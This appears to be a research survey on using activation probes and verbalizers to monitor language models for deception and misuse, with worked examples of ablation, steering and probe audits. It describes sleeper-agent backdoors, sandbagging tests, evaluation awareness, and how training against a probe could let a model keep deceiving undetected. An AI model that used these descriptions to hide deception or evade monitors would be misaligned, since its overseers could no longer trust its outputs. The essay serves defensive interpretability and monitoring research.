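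Whether an explanation comes from the activations or from the verbalizer's memory matters a great deal when a monitor has to identify what the model was representing as it wrote a particular reply. It may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, since both sources derive from the audited model's weights.

### Improving the oracles

The first activation oracles were hard to use. Earlier testers had found that the oracles invented details and that many of their answers were too vague to be wrong, and Bauer and colleagues set out to fix both problems. A third problem, text inversion, made it hard to tell whether a correct answer meant anything.

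They blamed the vagueness partly on the LatentQA questions, which often ask for details of a long prompt that an activation may not contain. An oracle trained on such questions learns to guess. To replace them, they had a language model split the subject model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The oracle received only the first part's activations. This rewards the oracle for finding where the reasoning is heading before the text states it.

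Bauer and colleagues also trained on text that the subject model had written, supplied activations from five neighboring layers and added activations to the oracle more strongly. On their new set of tests, *AObench*, the overall score (adjusted for chance) rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A combined score for avoiding invented details and other plain errors rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for being specific rose from 0.076 to 0.205. They describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in convenience, and say the oracles still frequently invent details.

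One AObench test controls for text inversion. It takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers those tokens would give the same answer each time. The improved oracles did considerably better on this test. The test doesn't rule out every kind of text inversion, because the activations also carry information from the earlier context, and an oracle might recover that instead.

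Some of the early failures were measurement problems. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". When Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUROC was 0.83. The oracle ranked the examples fairly well, but its threshold for answering "Yes" was badly placed, a problem that also affects lie-detection probes.

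Oracles also did better with activations from more tokens when explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle's explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50 tokens' activations. The latter score was slightly better than that of the subject model itself, Qwen3-8B, when it read the full text. The oracle began to score higher than Qwen3-8B somewhere above 20 tokens.

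The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for specific tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. When researchers can define and label a property in advance, a verbalizer may therefore add computation and uncertainty without improving detection.

They also trained a model on the same objective but gave it the full text up to that point instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. The result is still worth taking seriously because the text-only model started as a copy of the subject model, so it can compute much the same activations from the same text. If the result held up on every task, researchers could still use an oracle to find out what a particular activation contains, but it would be no better as a monitor than a text-only copy. The argument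 is weaker when the subject model has had further training that the copy hasn't, as with the secret words.

### From research tool to monitor

The computation these readers need limits how widely a company can use them. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. When one was trained for Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An activation oracle writes less, but answering one question still takes more computation than producing the activation did.

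*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a more ambitious plan for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behavior. Its proposed assistant would learn from a large collection of experiments on one subject model, practise on oversight tasks with verified answers, and then answer questions in words, such as whether the model has an objective that it wouldn't admit to. It would turn a question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it, so that an auditor could check the answer. The assistant's knowledge of the subject model would help with auditing, but it would bring back the PersonaQA problem if the assistant were used to read activations, because the assistant could answer from what it remembered about the model's past behavior.

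Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check future audits for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't write out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

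## Whether the model uses what the monitor reads

A property may be easy to decode from a model's activations and still have no influence on its output. Barez and colleagues treat this as part of the *probe causality problem*. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations, as in Harding's test for use, and check whether the model's behavior changes.

### Encoded but unnecessary

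By 2020 there was clear evidence that models encode information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense was useless for the task. They trained a second set, of the same design, on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for tense.

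In one type of network, the probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8% respectively, but the networks trained without a use for tense still encoded about as much of it as the others.

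The researchers used an artificial task so that they could fully control which information was useful. A network read two strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in a random half of the strings, so the *c* revealed nothing about the answer. Every probe they tried, with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units, could still tell which strings contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. Larger probes weren't reliably better. Networks with smaller internal vectors kept less of the useless information.

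Limiting the probe's capacity would therefore not have exposed the problem. These were small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, but current language models have much larger activations and so more room for information they don't need.

### Removing a direction and pushing along it

The most direct test of use is *ablation*, which removes a direction from the activations while the model is running. If $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ with

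$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

Suppose activations have only two numbers and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. A lie produces the activation $(5, 0)$, which scores 3 along $u$, and an honest reply produces $(2, -4)$, which scores −2. Ablation gives

$$(5, 0) - 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$$
$$(2, -4) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$$

The two activations are now identical, so no later layer can use them to tell the lie from the honest reply.

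*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction instead: $h' = h + \alpha u$. With $\alpha = -5$, the lie's activation becomes $(2, -4)$, the same as the honest reply's. With $\alpha = -50$, it becomes $(-25, -40)$, which is unlike the original activation of either reply.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation changes the behavior | The model uses information along this direction | Ablation also removed something else the model needs |
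| Ablation changes nothing | The model doesn't need this direction at this layer | The model has another copy, or later layers work it out again |
| Steering changes the behavior | Later layers respond to this direction | The push was strong enough to disturb something else |
| Steering changes nothing | Later layers don't respond to this direction | The push was too weak, or the behavior had no room to change |

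When researchers remove a probe's direction, they can easily overlook redundant copies of the information. Suppose a model stores the same fact twice, so that a lie gives $(1, 1)$ and an honest reply gives $(0, 0)$. If the probe reads only the first number, removing its direction leaves $(0, 1)$ for the lie and $(0, 0)$ for the honest reply, and later layers can still use the second number. Attention can also retrieve the relevant facts again from tokens the researcher didn't edit.

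Ablation can also remove too much, since other properties may share the direction. Canby and colleagues argued in a 2025 peer-reviewed conference paper that an intervention has to remove all of the property (completeness) and leave everything else intact (selectivity). Researchers usually check selectivity by removing random directions for comparison and confirming that the model still writes coherent answers.

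The main danger with steering is that a very strong push along $u$ can change the answer even if the model does not normally use $u$. Suppose the model instead uses another direction at nearly a right angle to $u$, with a cosine of 0.05. A push of 2 along $u$ moves the activation by only 0.1 along that other direction, but a push of 100 moves it by 5, which may be enough to change the answer. Because the model rescales activations between layers, a very large push also shrinks everything else in the activation. A gradual response to small pushes is therefore better evidence that the model uses $u$ than a large response to a large push.

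However, small pushes can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model uses the information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe recovered a secret bit perfectly, but small pushes along a truth direction had no consistent effect on the model's answers in two parts of the experiment. In one part, the model never answered truthfully even without a push, so the test could have detected only an increase in truthful answers. The effects of pushing every example the same way could also have cancelled out across trials, so the researchers repeated the test using the correct answer to set the sign of each push.

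The researcher also has to choose the right behavior to measure. If a representation of *having lied* forms only after the model has written the lie, removing it can't prevent that lie, though it might change whether the model later admits to lying.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to deal with redundant copies by removing directions repeatedly:

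1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, to within one percentage point.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in the input.

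| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

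The probes identified phrase boundaries well, but removing that information from the model slightly improved its word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the harm to word prediction, though six is a small sample.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. This version of BERT has activations of only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys almost everything, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step, word prediction recovered to only 73.8%. For the other properties, it recovered almost fully or better.

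The results also depended on which layer the property was removed from. BERT might have used phrase boundaries before the last layer. In a harder version of the task, with the target word hidden, removing them from the middle layers reduced performance the most, although the effect was small for the starts of phrases. Later layers could also rebuild a removed property. With the words visible, removing information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points. The method removes only what linear classifiers can find, so the later layers may have recovered the parts of speech from nonlinear information that remained.

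Conversely, a failed probe doesn't show that a network isn't using the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In early layers, the image patches that contained objects determined the answer, although probes on them predicted the total poorly. In the last layers, probes read the total easily from patches all over the image, but attention no longer seemed to carry it to the token that produces the answer.

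### Truth probes and personas

People who use lie detectors that read truth from activations usually assume that the same representation influences what the model says. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this assumption on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models accepted between 41% and 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Linear truth probe readings also shifted towards "true" on these statements.

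When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the effect of the persona shrank by only 0% to 13%. If a model accepted 60% of the falsehoods with the persona and 5% without it, shrinking the effect by 13% would still leave it accepting about 53%. This suggests that the persona doesn't change the model's answers mainly by changing what the model represents as true.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A close correlation with the output, even at that position, is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Ghosh is confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The models could still rely on a nonlinear representation of truth, or on copies that the ablation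 missed.

Earlier in the year, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* whether role-play changes only a model's words or also what it represents as true. A post about this work compares falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed with other falsehoods on the same topics. The personas suppressed the era's beliefs less than the other falsehoods, for every method of inducing a persona and for almost every persona. A separate probe trained to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe, so the truth probe wasn't simply detecting what the persona would say.

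Together, the two studies suggest that a persona affects whatever truth probes read, but that the model produces its answer mostly by other means. A lie detector that compared the probe's reading with the reply would show that they agreed, even though what the probe read had little effect on the reply.

### Audits of safety probes

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that Bürger's general truth direction does influence Gemma 2 9B's answers when the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed 18% of the model's true-or-false answers.

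They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features and asked which ones were responsible. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18% |
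| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, counting how active they were | 18% |
| 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model | 12% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | about 1% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe had a weak effect, even though it took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the 16 features that ranked high in both lists. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes didn't come from garbled output.

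Removing features that influenced the model's answers didn't make it honest. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that ranked high in both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features apparently pushed the model towards answering "True", whether or not it was correct.

The same study shows why "the direction that the probe reads" can be ambiguous. A logistic probe kept a training accuracy of at least 98% under different penalties on large weights, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties. An ablation test on one of these probes might therefore provide little evidence about another that is just as accurate.

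Independent researchers have also begun to audit whether safety probes decode what they are meant to and whether the model uses that information. One 2026 audit examined a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 but fell to 0.50 when the auditor deleted a single tag from the prompt. Deleting a random passage of the same length made almost no difference. Ablating the probe's direction also didn't remove the behavior that the direction was supposed to explain.

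The same audit confirmed a direction for *refusal* that Arditi and colleagues had identified earlier. On pairs of prompts that shared trigger words, the direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for simple text statistics. Ablating it reduced the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while ablating a random direction changed the rate by only 2 percentage points. Adding the refusal direction raised the rate to 98%. Subtracting it gave less convincing evidence, because this changed the rate by 18 points and a push along an unrelated direction changed it by 17.

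Another test from 2026 found that the result can depend on how researchers extract a direction. In Gemma 2, two directions for refusal both detected it well and could steer it. Removing the direction from a logistic classifier reduced refusals. Removing the other, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, increased refusals by 3 percentage points. After a correction for unrelated variation within each class, removing that direction reduced refusals by 17 points. For sycophancy in Llama 3, removing the uncorrected difference between averages worked, but removing the logistic direction didn't.

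In peer-reviewed work from 2026, researchers applied Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to large language models and found that steering along truth probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. This gives some grounds for optimism about the probes, but it shows only that a model responds when someone shifts its activations along a direction. Ghosh's results suggest that the model may not normally use that direction to arrive at its answer.

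### A nonlinear probe has no single direction to remove

These tests are harder to apply to more powerful probes. For example, the quadratic probe that solves the XOR example computes $(a - b)^2$. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 makes the two values differ when $b$ is 0 and match when $b$ is 1, so the same change raises the probe's score in one case and lowers it in the other.

Ablation does no better. The probe reads only the difference between $a$ and $b$. Removing that direction replaces both numbers with their average:

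| Original $(a, b)$ | After ablation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | yes |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | no |

The original probe now gives every case a score of zero. But a different quadratic reader can still detect every disagreement, because the average $m$ is 0.5 when the two facts differ and 0 or 1 when they agree, so $4m(1-m)$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. The researcher would have to remove $a$ and $b$ as well to erase the disagreement completely, and any change in the model's behavior might then come from losing those facts.

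A researcher could instead adjust each activation separately until the probe's score changes. But a flexible probe may respond to tiny changes that have no effect on the subject model, or the adjustment may alter much more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues' method could in principle remove a property nonlinearly, but they had no suitable technique for doing so.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

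*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that a more sophisticated causal test has the same weakness if researchers place no limit on its complexity. One of its experiments uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". A proposed algorithm first works out whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse, then uses that fact to choose a name. To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers proceed as follows:

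1. Run the network on two sentences, and take the activations $h$ and $\tilde h$ from the same layer.
2. Use a reversible map $\phi$ to convert each activation into new variables, one part of which is supposed to hold the order of the names.
3. Replace that part of $\phi(h)$ with the same part of $\phi(\tilde h)$, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

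The share of correct answers is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers train $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy, so $\phi$ has a capacity, just as a probe does.

The paper's proof that a perfect map always exists rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer preserves the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
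- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If the activation identifies the input, an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then does the task itself, much like a probe that recovers the text and answers from it.

In practice, training found good maps even where the last assumption failed. The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the name task. But a nonlinear map matched the algorithm to models of every size, trained or untrained. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map gave near-perfect results at every stage of training. Linear maps followed the model's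 performance much more closely. They still sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned part of it.

On a task about whether pairs of numbers were equal, however, one of the three proposed algorithms didn't match the network at much above 50% under any of the maps, probably because even the nonlinear map was too small. The maps for the name task also failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. The paper concludes that success on new kinds of input should be central to such tests, since the proof guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that it can be learned from limited data.

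Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps is another response, but it requires a reason to think that the model stores the property linearly. Makelov and colleagues also warned that swapping even a linear part of an activation can create an "interpretability illusion" by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues disputed that argument, so researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for linear tests.

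### Relying on a by-product

A monitor can rely on information the model doesn't use until further training removes it. Results from Ravichander and colleagues suggest that ordinary training often leaves such information in place, so it may last for some time. Training a model to lie might remove it sooner, which may be one reason the activation-based detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did worse on models trained to lie.

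Training against the monitor is more dangerous. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe flags it, and the probe reads a by-product that the model doesn't use, the model can lose that by-product without performing any worse and continue to deceive undetected. Losing a property that the model needs would hurt its performance, but it could instead learn to store that property in a form that the probe can't read.

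An ablation test can go out of date as well. Anthropic observed that the causal effects of individual features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during later training. A developer would therefore need to check a probe against newly confirmed examples after each round of training, even if the model was using the property at the last test.

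## How much attribution each kind of monitor needs

Not every monitor needs all of these tests. How many it needs depends on what its operator takes a flag to mean. A flag can stand for one of three claims:

- *Content flag*: "This exchange helps build a weapon."
- *Conduct flag*: "This action breaks the user's instructions."
- *Belief flag*: "The model believes this is false."

A content flag is right or wrong regardless of which model wrote the exchange. If the monitor recognises a weapon design entirely by itself, the flag is still correct, so content flags need no attribution.

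A belief flag is a claim about what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a knowing falsehood, as they define it, can be objectively true. Suppose an agent believes that a backup failed but tells the user that it succeeded. If the backup did succeed, a monitor that checks facts will pass the reply, even though the agent contradicted its own belief. The same monitor will flag an agent that misreads an error message and sincerely reports a success that never happened. A fact-checking monitor therefore reliably identifies knowing falsehoods only when the agent's beliefs are accurate.

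### Conduct flags and the rules behind them

For a conduct flag, something has to compare the action with the instructions, though the monitor may do this itself. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that many detectors flag violations without making this comparison. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400 days. A guard model (a language model fine-tuned to classify text) correctly flags the case, but it also does so when the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

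They call this *rule blindness*. Their own linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 areas of regulation with the correct rule and 0.955 with no rule. Another guard model, which accepts custom rules, correctly cited the position of the relevant clause at least 91% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

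Sadhu and colleagues then built a test in which the rule matters. Each item combines two rules with two scenarios. The first scenario violates only the first rule, and the second violates only the second. The labels therefore follow an XOR pattern, and neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label by itself.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probes trained on other cases | 0.50–0.54 |
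| Guard model that accepts custom rules | 0.54 |
| Best probe trained on this test (a small neural network) | 0.67 |
| Language model answering in one token | 0.51 |
| The same language model, reasoning in writing first | 0.85 |

The last figure comes from 40 of the 200 items, and the researchers didn't match the computing budgets, so the figure mainly shows that the test is solvable. The probes' low scores suggest that the subject models had not made the comparison in a form the probes could easily use. A conduct monitor therefore doesn't need attribution, but one that uses little compute may also fail to make the comparison.

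Hollinsworth and colleagues use a question to prompt their sabotage monitors to make the comparison, and its wording affects what a flag means. On BashArena, where long runs caused false alarms, they replaced the general question about unrequested actions with a more specific one about "actions towards a hidden side task". A crossed test would suit such monitors. For example, disabling a firewall could be the assigned task in one run and sabotage in another, and a monitor that flagged both would be reacting only to the action.

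### Should errors be the only test?

One view is that only a monitor's errors matter. A missed attack does the same harm whether the monitor misread the model or misunderstood the text, so developers should add capacity as long as it improves detection on new data. Kramár and colleagues chose their misuse probes for Gemini this way. They set thresholds to minimise a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks, and trained probes from many random starting points to find ones that performed well. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system for improving programs, to search for new probe designs with a similar target. That target does not depend on whether the model or the probe works out the answer.

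Barez and colleagues are strict about what probes can show, but they defend this view for safety filters. They argue that such a filter only has to detect danger, not explain the mechanism behind it. Their example is a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", paired once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The detector identified the dangerous mode with an AUROC above 0.99.

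The opposing view is that attribution matters even to someone who only wants fewer errors, because a monitor that works from the text will fail when the text contains no evidence, and a test on ordinary transcripts won't expose this weakness. Adding harder cases to the test works well for misuse, because people can usually label a request by reading it. It works less well for deception, because researchers have few examples they can label with confidence, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues. Evidence of attribution can partly make up for the missing examples by giving a reason to expect success on cases nobody has collected. But that evidence also comes mostly from artificial models, so it may not carry over to other models.

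Attribution also affects whether a monitor adds anything to a text-only monitor. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measures what a monitor gains from the activations of the original run. In one task, a model judges whether the person who posted an anecdote online was in the wrong, after a user has hinted at an answer. The monitor has to predict whether the hint changed the model's answer. The researchers determine this by running the model again without the hint, and the monitor doesn't see that second run.

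Each monitor is a small set of extra weights that switches on inside the subject model after the exchange ends. The researchers trained some monitors on the original run and others on altered versions of it, in which the same model processed nearly the same content differently. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original run | 0.96–0.98 |
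| The same words, packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same conversation, with a notice that it is a replay | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only how strongly the model preferred its answer | 0.92–0.96 |

On both tasks in the study, access to the original run improved on the best altered version by at most 0.014. The gain was larger on examples where a paraphrase changed the model's behavior, which is consistent with the outcome depending on details of that particular run. The result partly supports both sides, since most of the monitor's success did not require the original computation, but some of it did, in cases where a second reading could easily go wrong. The altered versions still ran through the subject model, so the study doesn't show that an unrelated text monitor would do as well. A developer who cares only about errors can also argue that a probe is worth having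 because it takes little compute, even if it adds no information.

The strongest reason to insist on attribution is that an accusation of lying needs justification. Even a correct belief flag doesn't establish deception in the full sense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. Only bluffing is the kind of strategic deception that the paper aims to detect.

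Language models are hard to place on this scale. The paper describes a model trained to assess loan applications, which was rewarded for favoring certain nationalities and penalized for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants from disfavored groups more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may only have learned to use harsher wording. The sleeper agent raises the same doubt, since its dangerous mode may be a reflex triggered by the date. Barez and colleagues' filter can still be useful, but its accuracy doesn't justify calling what it detects "deceptive intent".

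Someone who judges monitors only by their errors can answer that a flag is just a reason to investigate. I think this is a good answer as long as nobody later cites the flag as a finding about the model.

 The disagreement matters most for belief flags, because their errors are the hardest to measure.

### An illustrative choice between three monitors

The figures in this example are invented. A company can attach three readers to its model: a linear probe on one token, an attention probe like those built for Gemini, and a verbalizer that answers yes-or-no questions about activations. For comparison, it also has a language model that reads only the text. The company trains each reader to detect misuse, then separately to detect lies. The control task again uses one coin flip per scenario to label all of that scenario's transcripts.

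For the same-text test, the company uses two models, each with a different secret. It fills in the same replies for both, half denying a secret and half admitting to it, so every transcript is a lie from one model and honest from the other. None of the readers has trained on these models.

| Test | Linear probe | Attention probe | Verbalizer | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse caught at 1% false alarms, new kinds of prompts | 74% | 91% | 93% | 92% |
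| Computing cost (text monitor = 100) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 150 | 100 |
| Lies in ordinary transcripts (AUROC) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Coin flips (accuracy) | 58% | 86% | 90% | not tested |
| Same-text pairs (AUROC) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

For misuse, the company should deploy the attention probe. Out of 1,000 attacks, the linear probe misses 260, the attention probe 90 and the verbalizer 70. The verbalizer would catch 20 more attacks than the attention probe, but it would cost more than having a second language model read everything. The attention probe's score on coin flips shows that it can memorise scenarios, but memorising helps little on new kinds of prompts. The same-text result doesn't matter here, because a request for help with an attack is harmful whichever model receives it.

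The company should cite the linear probe as evidence of deception, although it is the worst of the four monitors at detecting ordinary lies. The verbalizer's score drops from 0.96 to 0.61 when the text can't give the answer away, so it probably relied mostly on the text. The attention probe does better, but it contains a small neural network, which could have detected separately that the model has the secret and that the reply denies it, then compared the two itself. A linear probe that only added signals for those two facts would score 0.50, so the actual probe's 0.78 is evidence that the activations already contained some form of the comparison.

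A linear probe can support the general claim that a model registers some of its lies, but accusing the model of lying in a particular reply takes more evidence. Suppose the probe catches 40% of lies and flags 10% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 40 lies and 990 honest replies, so only about 4% of its flags are correct.

### Combining a rich monitor with a restricted one

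The company can use both probes. A rich monitor can screen all the traffic, and an auditor can then investigate the flags that might involve a lie:

1. Check whether the transcript alone shows that the statement is false. If a tool result contradicts the reply, the auditor can cite the tool result.
2. If it doesn't, apply a linear probe to the activations from when the model wrote the reply. The auditor should fix the probe and its threshold beforehand, since trying several probes makes a chance agreement more likely.
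3. Ask the model the same question without the suspected incentive to lie, and see whether its answer changes.
4. Run causal tests to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads.

Agreement between the two monitors is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both read the same model and can react to the same misleading cue. A negative result from the linear probe doesn't rule out a problem, since the relevant information may not be linearly available.

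To show that a lie was strategic, an auditor would also need to vary what the model believes about its audience. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A model that tells the same lie when the lie can't work may be acting from habit too.

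An auditor could also use Steinhardt's proposed oversight assistant without trusting its judgment, because it writes each test as a short program that anyone can run. For example, one program tests for deliberate underperformance by generating 20 tasks and giving each to the model twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation. Another language model rates the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The evidence is the measured gap, so it doesn't matter how the assistant thought of the test. But the gap shows only how the model behaved, and the label might have lowered the scores for some reason other than an intention to underperform.

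### Standards for reporting probe evidence

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) say in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that this kind of evidence has no widely enforced standards. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because of the methods they used. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticisms, and gradually turn good practice into guidelines. Their early suggestions include testing methods on random models or scrambled labels, reporting negative cases and following probes with causal interventions. They want the guidelines kept minimal, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor.

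Barez and colleagues set out six standards for probing studies: report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, test causal relevance, show results for every layer, distinguish encoding from use, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They consider probes suitable for triage but not for judging whether a model is safe or aligned. These standards suit claims about a model. Applied to a misuse filter, the preference for simple probes could cost detection for no benefit, unless better detection counts as a reason for the extra complexity. The evidence worth reporting therefore depends on the flag:

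| Flag | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| Content | Errors at the working threshold on new kinds of text, cost, and a comparison with a text monitor |
| Conduct | The same, plus cases where one action is allowed in one context and forbidden in another |
| Belief | Errors on lies with verified beliefs, control tasks, same-text pairs and causal tests |

A comparison with a baseline can mislead if researchers don't report how they trained both probes. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, studied whether an image classifier's internal signals help probes predict if the classifier is right, beyond what its stated confidence provides. As a check, they replaced the real labels with artificial ones that depended only on confidence, so the internal signals could add nothing. Small neural-network probes still showed a gain in 308 of 600 comparisons,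 while linear probes never did.

The false gains came from the rule for choosing which version of a probe to keep during training. The software kept the most accurate version, but the researchers were comparing the quality of the probabilities. In a follow-up with fixed training runs, choosing versions by probability quality reduced the false gains from 50 in 120 comparisons to none. However, the corrected comparison missed a weak but real signal in all 40 trials. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often the whole procedure finds a false signal and how often it misses a real one. They also treat a probe's practical benefit and the interpretation of what it reads as separate claims.

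Perfect aliasing, where two labels match in every training example, can be just as misleading. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model learns to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies may learn the model's expected answer instead of the true bit, because the two always match in those conversations. For one model that always lied to rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had a perfect AUROC, so the low score did not mean that the model had stopped encoding the bit.

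The same paper warns against training a new probe for every condition. Over 14 versions of a system prompt, newly trained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which could be mistaken for large changes inside the model. A probe trained once and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. The paper recommends reporting both results, and training on honest and deceptive examples wherever labeled ones exist. Developers monitoring a model they have never caught lying may not have any labeled examples of deception.
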